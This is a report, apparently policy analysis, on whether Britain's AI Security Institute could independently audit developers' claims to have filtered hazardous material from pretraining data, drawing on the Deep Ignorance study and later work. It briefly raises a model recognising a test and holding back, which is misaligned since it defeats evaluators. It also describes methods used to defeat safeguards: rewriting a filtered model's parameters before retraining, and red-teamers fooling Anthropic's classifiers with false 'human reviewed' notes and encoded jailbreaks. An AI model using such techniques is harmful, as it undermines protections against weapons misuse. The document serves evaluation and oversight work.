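# Government AI safety institutes as research partners and possible auditors of training-data filtering

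## Filtering claims, safety institutes and what makes an assessor independent

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen documents from the text that an AI model first learns from. For a large language model, that text is often trillions of words of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and most of what the model knows about subjects such as chemistry or medieval history comes from it. If, before training, the developer removes documents on a hazardous topic, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the model should finish training without that knowledge. Some developers say that they do this.

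Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so the screening usually runs in stages. A fast first pass searches for words that rarely occur outside the topic, such as the names of particular pathogens or laboratory techniques. Documents that contain enough of them go on to a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely each document is to be hazardous. The developer sets a threshold on that score, deletes everything above it and trains on the rest. A low threshold also removes vaccine research and textbook virology, which makes the model worse at ordinary biology. A high threshold leaves more residue, meaning documents on the target topic that the filter failed to remove.

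Filtering training data is attractive because most other safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the model and try to stop it coming out. Developers train the model to refuse, or put a monitor between the model and the user. People find ways round refusals, and they can train the refusals away in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Knowledge the model never acquired is harder to extract, although a determined user can still supply it by further training or by pasting a document into the conversation.

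### Why a developer's word does not settle the matter

Outsiders have very little way to check a developer's claim that it filtered its training data. Developers keep that data private, partly for commercial advantage and partly because of copyright disputes, so outsiders can usually inspect only the finished model, whose answers are ambiguous evidence. If a tester asks a model fifty questions about pathogen enhancement and gets fifty useless answers, the filter may have worked. But the model may have learned the material, and the developer may then have trained it to refuse or claim not to know, in which case anyone who removes that later training recovers the knowledge. The tester may also have asked badly, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Useful answers are also ambiguous, because a capable model can put them together from biology textbooks that no sensible filter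 would remove.

Testers also tend to measure proxy knowledge, the harmless expert knowledge that usually accompanies the dangerous kind, because a public list of dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. A low score shows that the model lacks the proxy knowledge. Concluding that the corpus held no dangerous documents requires a further, fairly large inference. The developer's statement may also be vague, since "we removed material on biological weapons" is true whether the filter caught nearly all of that material or only a tenth of it.

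Unverified claims are common across AI safety. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on outside assessors that companies select. This is a slight overstatement, because government institutes also test some models, though in Britain at least they need the company's permission. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the country's arrangements, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Claims about filtering are especially hard to verify, because outsiders can buy access to a released model and test it but can't buy access to the documents its developer removed.

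### Research, testing and audit

People often mean different jobs when they talk about checking filters. One is filtering research, which means inventing and comparing methods. Researchers assemble a corpus, filter it in several ways, train a model on each version and measure what each model knows and what it has lost. They hold all the data, so they know exactly what went in. Their results can show that a method works under conditions they controlled, but not whether a particular company applied it properly.

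Model testing means examining a finished model's behaviour without seeing its training data. Testers question the model, set it tasks and try to break its safeguards. They learn what the model can do, which for many purposes matters more than how it came to be that way, but for the reasons above they cannot infer from its behaviour what the training data contained.

A filter audit is an outside examination of the training data, the filter and its records, to check a developer's claim about what it removed. The auditor would need to see at least the following:

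- Samples of the corpus as it stood after filtering, to look for residue, and samples of the discarded documents, to see whether the filter was hitting the right target. The auditor has to draw both, since a developer who picks the samples can pick clean ones.
- The filter itself: the keyword lists, the classifier, the threshold and any exemptions, such as a scientific archive that the developer let through unscreened. The auditor should be able to run the filter again and get the same result.
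- Logs that link the filtered data to the trained model. A developer can take a cryptographic fingerprint of every data file after filtering, and the auditor can compare the fingerprints with the record of files that the training run read. Without that link, a developer could show a clean corpus and have trained on a different one.
- The data from later rounds of training, which can put back what the filter took out.

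Of the items on this list, the discarded documents are awkward to share, because a developer should be especially reluctant to give a private consultancy everything that a good classifier judged useful for biological weapons. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because the work requires access to very sensitive knowledge. That argument seems even stronger when the work involves reading the discarded documents. An auditor also needs staff who can rerun a classifier over an enormous corpus and interpret a training log, and few organisations have both the security clearances and the engineers.

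### The UK AI Security Institute

Safety institutes come closest to being independent assessors. These are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, usually without enforcement powers. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help.

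The founding paper gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to drive foundational research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies and the public. Its list of possible research projects included techniques to analyse training data "for bias or otherwise concerning properties" and methods to verify that developers comply with regulatory frameworks, which is close to a filter audit. It also included new approaches to making AI systems safer. The institute's dual role, helping to develop safety methods and assessing others' use of them, therefore dates from its founding. Ministers have since described the institute in similar terms. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, told the Commons in an answer that it researches risks and develops potential mitigations (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan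 Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute has also worked on filtering directly, in the Deep Ignorance study with the research group EleutherAI.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (still AISI). In a letter to a Commons committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. Filtering weapons-related material from training data falls within this narrower remit.

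The institute's place in government changed again on 22 July 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's home page still named the abolished department in October. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now direct the institute, and signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors at the end of November.

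AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October, nearly two years' funding at the existing rate, but did not give the period the money covers.

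The institute has received money but no legal powers. The founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful developers, but the government had not brought in legislation on the subject by October 2026 (Rough, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2026).

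AISI therefore sees only what companies voluntarily agree to show it. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said this leaves it uncertain whether AISI will get access to new models before release, whether companies will disclose incidents, and whether any action will follow when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. Auditing a filter would go well beyond model testing because it requires access to the training data, which AISI cannot require companies to provide.

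### Five threats to independence

In 2023, ministers described the institute's value as evaluation "independent of commercial pressures". A public body with a Treasury budget largely has that kind of independence. Financial auditors use a broader definition, which they had to develop because the companies whose accounts they check also pay them.

The standard text, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA)'s *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind is the assessor's actual ability to reach a conclusion without influences that distort professional judgment. An auditor has independence in appearance when a reasonable and informed third party, looking at the facts, would be unlikely to conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. An assessor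 can have either one without the other. A scrupulous researcher may judge an old colleague's filter fairly and still look compromised, and a biased one may have no visible ties. Much of the code concerns appearance because that is all outsiders can inspect.

Accountants call a circumstance that might damage independence a "threat", which does not imply that anyone has misbehaved. They identify the threats, evaluate whether each is at an acceptable level and, where one is too high, remove its cause, apply a safeguard or decline the work. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), presents the reasonable and informed third party test as a required part of the evaluation. The code recognises five threats.

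| Threat | What it means | An example from filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Assessors judge too kindly something that they or their colleagues made | An institute audits a filter that runs on a classifier its own researchers designed |
| Self-interest | Assessors soften a finding because they stand to lose money, access or standing | An institute plays down residue because the developer could stop sharing unreleased models |
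| Familiarity | Close or long working ties make assessors too trusting | Auditors accept an excuse for missing logs from people with whom they have written papers |
| Advocacy | Assessors have promoted a position so far that they lose objectivity about it | An institute that has urged filtering on ministers is slow to report that a filter failed |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters assessors from acting objectively | A developer hints that it will end cooperation if the institute publishes its sample counts |

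One circumstance can create several threats at once, as Dhillon points out in a teaching text based on the Australian version of the code. A safety institute is likely to be in this position. Joint work on a filter may produce a classifier (self-review), friendships (familiarity) and a public commitment to the method (advocacy).

The code assumes a client who pays a fee, so parts of it need adapting for AISI, which depends on developers for access to their models rather than for money. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access returned, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who describe the institute's whole operating model as revolving around early access. The episode shows that AISI can lose access quickly for reasons unrelated to the quality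 of its work, though it is no evidence that AISI has ever softened a finding. A reasonable third party would probably count this vulnerability as both a self-interest threat and an opening for intimidation.

An institute can also face pressure from its own government, a source of pressure that the accountants' table of clients and auditors does not readily suggest. According to a November 2026 Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), staff at AISI's American counterpart, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, where AISI now sits, also leads the civil service's adoption of AI. That need not bias anyone's judgment, but a department that wants people to trust AI has some reason to welcome a finding that a filter works.

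Of the threats to an assessor's independence, familiarity is perhaps the hardest to avoid. The institute recruits from the companies it tests, and its website advertises senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became its vice-chair in the autumn (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), once led OpenAI's governance team. But a government that refused to hire such people would have few staff able to audit a filter.

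Of these threats, self-review is the most obvious for an institute that has helped to develop filtering. *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a set of study notes from aCOWtancy, words the accountants' code so that the threat covers earlier work by "another individual within the professional accountant’s firm" as well as the assessor's own. On that reading, giving the audit to a different team in the same institute would not remove the threat.

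In filtering, the threat to an auditor's independence is technical as well as psychological. Suppose an institute's researchers write a keyword list that omits the older names of certain agents, and a developer adopts it. Documents that use only the older names will pass through the filter. Even honest auditors will miss these documents if they search the remaining corpus with the same list. Auditors who wrote their own list from scratch might catch them. But people who have built filters know where filters tend to fail, and an auditor who has never trained a classifier may not think to ask about exemptions or older names.

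How serious this is depends on what the institute contributed. If its researchers published a general method and a company later built its own filter based on it, the auditors would be reviewing the company's work, though they might take some pride in the method. If the company runs the institute's own classifier at a threshold that institute staff recommended, the auditors would be reviewing their colleagues' decisions. The self-interest threat does not depend on the institute's contribution. An institute that had never worked on a filter would still face it in full if it relied on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

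## The Deep Ignorance study by EleutherAI and the UK institute

AISI carried out the *Deep Ignorance* study with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and releases open models. How much of its own work AISI would be reviewing in a filter audit depends largely on this study. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons, trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, and then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They published the study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The conference version (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

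Research of this kind is rare outside companies because training a model from scratch is expensive. The pretraining runs for this study used a computing contract worth $476,000. Companies can afford such experiments, but EleutherAI points out in a blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that they have little incentive to publish the details. By mid-2025, several developers had mentioned filtering in their documentation, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A good part of the public evidence that filtering works therefore comes from this study by EleutherAI and AISI.

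### How the filter works

The team started from a public biosecurity dataset, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It contains 24,453 scientific papers with proxy knowledge, 66,360 papers on general biology, and nearly 1,300 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, research that serves medicine but could also serve a weapons programme.

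The filter's first pass flags any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. To build the list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, read 15,231 of the proxy papers and extract scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. The model then judged whether each term, on its own, related to biological risk. The team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the WMDP papers, which left 6,178 terms. Some are obscure, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", are common in biology.

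Flagged documents can then go to a classifier. The team trained a small text model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. The WMDP papers are nearly all scientific articles, but a model could learn the same material from a lecture or an exam, so the team had a language model rewrite some of the papers in those forms. It also had a language model label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and gives each chunk a probability of being hazardous. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter deletes the whole document.

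The study's headline figure, 8.42% of pretraining documents removed, comes from the keyword list alone, which deleted about 34.5 million of some 410 million web documents. In its main experiments, the team used the classifier only on the data for annealing, a last stage of pretraining on richer material. This stage used 50 billion tokens (word fragments), including a lot of scientific text, and followed 500 billion tokens of web pages. When the team ran both the keyword list and the classifier over all the data and raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. The designers' choice of how cautious to be therefore determines whether roughly 30 million documents are kept.

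On a labelled test set that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Hazardous documents are much rarer in a real web corpus, so the harmless share is presumably higher there. Even with both stages and the strict threshold, the filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

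Mistakes like these removed some good data, but preparing the classifier and running both filtering stages over the entire corpus added only 0.83% to the compute needed for one training run.

### What the filtered models lost

The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Only the training data differed, so the team could attribute differences between the models to the filter.

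Those differences were hard to measure accurately because the answer options in multiple-choice questions can contain clues. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also prepared a version of the test that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The download page for EleutherAI's baseline model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, gives scores for the whole model family, including these four.

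| Filter | Removed in pretraining | Removed in annealing | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, options hidden | General tests (average of four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |

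With the answer options hidden, the model filtered with the keyword list did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models in the table scored 9 to 13 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so the filters removed roughly a quarter to a half of its advantage. Some of what remained may be skill at multiple-choice tests, but EleutherAI's general description in its post, that scores fell to near random chance, fits the hidden-options test better than the multiple-choice one. General ability hardly changed, and no filtered model in the table lost more than about half a point on the average of the general tests.

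The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when it is given hazardous text. The two methods worked about equally well before any tampering. The team then trained the protected models further on the removed subject, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model could. Circuit breaking failed early. The filtered models' scores on the subject rose, but after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens they were still below the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects.

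Filtering gave almost no protection when the prompt contained the relevant information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put each abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one because they needed only reading comprehension. Circuit breaking blocked this attack, so using both methods covered more kinds of attack than either alone. No combination the team tried withstood further training and a supplied abstract at the same time.

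The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. It then tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These resisted further training only slightly better than unfiltered models, and examples in the prompt more easily led them to give harmful answers. The team suspects that filtering works for knowledge, which a model must get from particular documents, but fails for dispositions such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. If so, a developer's claim to have filtered out "harmful content" may be true without being good evidence that the model is safe.

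### Limits

Every hazard score in the study measures proxy knowledge, and the authors say that multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model would help someone build a weapon, which might also take skills such as using tools or interpreting images. The models were small, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. They were also weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 43% on the multiple-choice questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 65%. The experiments could not test whether a filter would hold back a far larger model that can reason its way from general biology to the missing facts.

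The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps of further training is not much. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand, so they put more weight on the difficulty of getting good data. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They note that tests like theirs can only set a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that other attacks would probably recover more.

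For a filter audit, the study's most important gap is that the team did not measure how well its filters worked on the corpus they filtered, because labelling enough of those documents would have taken a lot of work. The 98% catch rate comes from the labelled test set. For the real corpus, the team inferred from the drop in benchmark scores that the filter caught enough. Nobody knows how much of the targeted material remained, even in the most thoroughly documented public example of filtering, and an auditor of a developer's filter would have to estimate that amount first.

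The study also relied on WMDP at nearly every stage. WMDP's papers supplied the keyword list and much of the classifier's training data, its questions measured what the models had lost, and the further training used its papers again. This makes for a clean experiment, but a hazardous subject missing from WMDP would pass through the filter and would not show up in the scores.

### Who did what

Seven of the ten authors gave AISI as their affiliation, and two of the seven also belonged to a research group at Oxford. The other three came from EleutherAI. The statement of contributions shows that AISI and EleutherAI split the work more evenly than the author list suggests.

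Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea for the study. Kyle O'Brien, also of EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining and fixed the problems with the benchmark. Stephen Casper of AISI led the experiments with comparison safeguards and the adversarial evaluation, which consisted of attempts to get the missing knowledge back into the models. O'Brien and Casper share first authorship and each wrote much of the paper. Four more AISI researchers and one from EleutherAI gave technical, logistical and writing support, and Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal of AISI advised alongside Biderman.

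CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the processors on which EleutherAI developed the filters. The tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. A Cambridge fellowship partly paid for O'Brien's time. None of the large developers whose models AISI tests appears among the donors, so the study's funding gives no grounds for an ordinary financial self-interest threat.

On this record, AISI staff acted more as testers than as designers. This weakens the self-review threat, since an AISI auditor reviewing a similar filter at a company would mostly be judging choices that EleutherAI had made. The threat remains, however, because all ten authors put their names to the whole paper, and the accountants' code, on the reading given earlier, counts work by anyone in the same firm. Casper was also less detached than an outside tester would have been, because Casper was joint first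 author and the result was more impressive if the attacks failed. The authors say they made their attacks as strong as they could, and there is no reason to doubt it, but an outsider would have had more to gain from finding a stronger one.

### Judgements that AISI now stands behind

EleutherAI's post carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of its partners, so it does not commit AISI to those views. AISI's own post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, recommends techniques for making open-weight models safer. That post and the paper together commit AISI to several judgements that a filter audit would have to examine.

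- What counts as hazardous. The boundary comes from WMDP, together with written criteria that the team gave to the language model that labelled web documents. The instructions told the model to treat borderline documents as hazardous and to lean the same way on technical text about Covid. The team has published these two instructions but blacked out the criteria themselves.
- The benchmark. Using a WMDP score to decide whether a filter works means accepting that a model ignorant of the proxy knowledge is also ignorant of the dangerous kind.
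- A preference for over-removal. The authors say that they chose to delete too much rather than miss something, and the threshold of 0.0105 puts a number on that choice.
- The standard of success. The authors call a model resistant because its test scores stayed low through a fixed amount of further training.
- The claim that filtering works. AISI's post names training-data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, and says that filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious training than defences added afterwards.

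The other technique that AISI's post singles out is the "full-access audit", which tests the model rather than the training-data filter. The auditor gets the model's parameters and can tamper with them to see how bad the model could become, but doesn't get the training data.

Publicity for the study overstated the paper's findings. In a University of Oxford press release of 12 August 2025, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper reports that the models did learn during further training, though slowly, and EleutherAI's post says that the group does not expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data. The press release also says that the team removed "only the relevant materials", which the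 basketball tournament contradicts. Press releases often overstate, and this one came from a university, but an AISI researcher made the stronger claim under the institute's name, which is how an advocacy threat begins.

These commitments could make an auditor too harsh as well as too lenient. Suppose a developer runs a good classifier at a threshold of 0.5 and removes 1% of its documents. An AISI auditor who had adopted the institute's published preference for over-removal might call that lax, with some evidence, since the comparable model in the study kept more hazardous knowledge than the strictly filtered ones. If the developer sells to many biologists, it might reply that it had weighed the tradeoffs differently. The auditor would then be defending the institute's preference while judging whether the developer had told the truth about its filter, which is a separate question.

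### Later work

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) has since tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that an ordinary article with one hazardous passage loses only that passage. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove because their models, which had at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability. They measured how much less computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that was equally bad at medical text. For their largest models, the reduction was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering, and both effects grew with model size. That trend partly answers the objection that Deep Ignorance worked only because its models were small, although these models were even smaller. Rathi works at Anthropic and Stanford and Radford is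 independent, so AISI staff were not involved.

Rathi and Radford also trained a filtered model to refuse medical questions and found that it learned this better than an unfiltered one. This matters because some researchers had feared that a model must understand a hazard to decline requests about it.

Other results are less favorable to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), both at the Swiss university EPFL, compared filtering alone with a method that also uses some of the removed documents as a negative signal during pretraining, to push the model away from the subject. They also tested on medicine, and measured how much further training on medical papers a model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. At one billion parameters, a model protected by filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens, and one with the added suppression needed about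 2.1 million.

A hundred thousand tokens is far less than the 300 million that the Deep Ignorance models reportedly resisted. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the studies used different subjects and model sizes, and one measured how well a model predicts text while the other measured how well it answers exam questions. But whether a model counts as "resistant" depends heavily on how it is measured, so a filter could pass under the standard that AISI has endorsed and fail under Glarou and Jaggi's.

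The most direct challenge came in October 2026 from researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada and elsewhere, who used the released Deep Ignorance models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rewrote the filtered model's parameters in a mathematically equivalent form that left its answers unchanged, then trained it further on the hazardous subjects. In its original form, the filtered model reached 58.5% on the questions it was training on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. In its rewritten form, it reached 69.3%. The researchers could also rewrite the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that the resistance is an artefact of how the parameters are written, and that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own.

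Their own figures support a milder conclusion. On questions held back from training, which come closer to testing real knowledge, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so some of the gap remained. The runs were short and repeated only three times, and results varied widely between repeats. The researchers limit their claim to these runs and this amount of training. Still, a change that takes few resources and leaves the model's behaviour untouched closed most of a gap that had been attributed to missing knowledge on the basis of the original tests. No AISI staff took part in this study either.

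AISI researchers took a leading part in a study of filtering in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to design and study proteins, and developers usually release them with open weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at everything else. This effect grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found for text models.

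The team then trained the filtered models on the virus data that had been removed, which restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost less than 80 US dollars for the largest model and much less for smaller ones. The team calls filtering "moderately effective" but not durable against someone with modest resources and the right data, and suggests also controlling access to the models or the data. They trained only one model for each size and filter, which makes comparisons between sizes less certain. Protein sequences are also mostly public, so the obstacle that Deep Ignorance relied on, the difficulty of collecting good data, hardly exists in this field.

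Seven of this study's twelve authors belong to AISI, including two of the four joint first authors and one of the two senior authors. The work ran on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer funded by the British government. Deep Ignorance estimates that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse its filter for less than $100. That estimate seems a little hasty, because it is based on the cost of one run of the original tampering test, about $50, and the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one when that test ended. But nothing suggests that fully reversing the filter would cost much more.

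### Does open publication remove the conflict?

The Deep Ignorance team released its code and a family of 18 models, and EleutherAI invited others to try to break them. Rosati and colleagues took up the invitation without needing anyone's permission, and they published a result unfavorable to the study despite AISI's reputation.

None of the seven AISI researchers on the protein study had worked on Deep Ignorance, but their own institute had recommended the method on which they reached an unfavourable verdict. They also estimated how cheaply someone could undo their colleagues' filter. The accountants' code is based on the presumption that people in one firm go easy on each other's work. These researchers didn't, though it is probably easier for an institute to admit that filtering fails for protein models than to retract a claim about language models.

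Deep Ignorance also gives AISI's auditors specific questions to ask. If a developer says it ran "a keyword list and a classifier", they can ask whether the classifier ran on all of the data or only part of it. They can also ask what threshold the developer used, because the same classifier can remove 5% of a collection or 2% depending on the threshold.

However, an audit would depend on material that these researchers have not released. The Deep Ignorance team withheld the documents its filter removed and its criteria for what counted as hazardous, and the protein team withheld its models, its removed data and its code for further training. Both had sensible reasons, since this material might help someone misuse a model. Outsiders can therefore test whether a filtered language model behaves as reported, but they cannot check how the team separated hazardous text from harmless text, which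 is what a filter audit must judge.

AISI also does not control how often it will encounter its own work in audits. The filter code is public, so a developer can adopt it without telling anyone, and AISI could discover partway through an audit that its colleagues had set the threshold under review.

Outside researchers would also be unable to check an audit with their own tests. Rosati and colleagues could correct the earlier account in the autumn of 2026 because they could download the models and test them. In an audit, a developer would show AISI its corpus and discarded documents in confidence. If the auditors were too lenient about the unwanted material left in the corpus, no outside researcher could repeat the count.

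## What the UK institute can see at developers, and what it cannot

Auditing a filter requires the filtered corpus, the discarded documents and the training logs, which AISI can see only if developers agree to show them.

### What the agreements promise

Three access agreements between the British government and leading developers are public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI until July 2026, signed all three in 2025. They are memoranda of understanding, short statements of shared intentions that bind neither side.

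The oldest memorandum is with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Only one sentence of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns AISI. Under that sentence, Anthropic and the department "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. The rest covers public services, science, supply chains and start-ups. The memorandum does not commit Anthropic to submitting any model for testing.

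OpenAI committed to even less five months later. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards, among other things. Google DeepMind promised more. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", meaning its most capable ones. That memorandum runs for 36 months from December 2025. It does not define "priority" or "technical access", and Google DeepMind could stop cooperating without breaking a contract.

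None of the three memoranda mentions training data or filters. The parties also did not settle who may publish a test result or what a company must do when AISI finds a serious fault. Google DeepMind has a separate research memorandum with the institute that provides for shared access to data, but AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists the first research topics as monitoring models' written reasoning and AI's effects on the economy. Nothing suggests that the shared data includes a pretraining corpus.

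AISI and the developers may have fuller agreements that are not public. All three memoranda leave room for binding agreements, and a company that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model presumably requires them to sign a contract. A confidential contract could entitle AISI to see filter logs, or entitle the developer to block a report. The public cannot tell which, and this makes AISI look less independent.

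The Google DeepMind memorandum addresses one conflict of interest. The company gains no advantage in government procurement by taking part, and neither side intends to create an organisational conflict over future purchases. This protects the government as Google's customer, but the memorandum has no similar clause to protect it as Google's examiner. In the same memorandum, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, Google's cloud-computing business, agree to explore a "Gemini for Government" service for British departments, and Google DeepMind is to try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. OpenAI's memorandum likewise raises the possibility that the company will take part in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for new AI infrastructure. None of this shows that ministers have pressured AISI, but the department that housed it was also seeking partnerships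 with the companies it tested.

### What developers have shown AISI

Developers have shown AISI more than the memoranda require. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer that AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies by October 2025, some before release and some after (republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

How much a tester can learn depends on the kind of access. With ordinary access, a tester types in questions and reads the answers, as any customer could. A developer can also switch off some safeguards, so the tester can see what the model does when it isn't refusing, and explain how the safeguards work, so the tester knows where to look for weaknesses. The deepest access is to the model's parameters. Each step makes the tester less likely to miss a danger but makes a leak more damaging.

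Anthropic and OpenAI have both given AISI far more than ordinary access. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, they supplied "non-public tooling and safeguard details". Each company published its own account of the work in September 2025.

According to OpenAI, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to policy enforcement, and further training for the classifiers that monitor conversations.

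Anthropic described how AISI and its American counterpart tested the classifiers that guard Claude against requests about weapons. The testers got past an early version by inserting false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also built a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, by encoding harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic fixed the first weakness. It rebuilt the structure of its safeguards in response to the jailbreak, because patching that one trick would have left similar ones open.

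These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to tell, though AISI directed its own readers to them. AISI's later Frontier AI Trends Report offers some independent support. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* describes the report's finding that AISI's testers had once found universal jailbreaks in minutes but had come to need much longer, although they could still get round the protections of every system they tested.

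None of this work involved training-data filtering. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI access to classifiers that screen conversations with a finished model, while a data filter's classifier screens documents before training begins. But the two kinds are technically similar, so a developer willing to explain one to government testers in confidence could presumably explain the other. The table compares what a filter auditor would need with what AISI is known to have had.

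| What an auditor might ask for | In a public agreement | Known to have reached AISI |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, before release | Google DeepMind only, as "priority technical access" | Yes, from several developers |
| A version with some safeguards off | No | Yes, from OpenAI, and in AISI's own cyber tests |
| Details of a classifier | No | Yes, for classifiers that watch conversations |
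| The filtered corpus and the discarded documents | No | No reported case |
| Logs linking the filtered data to the trained model | No | No reported case |

### Who decides what the public hears

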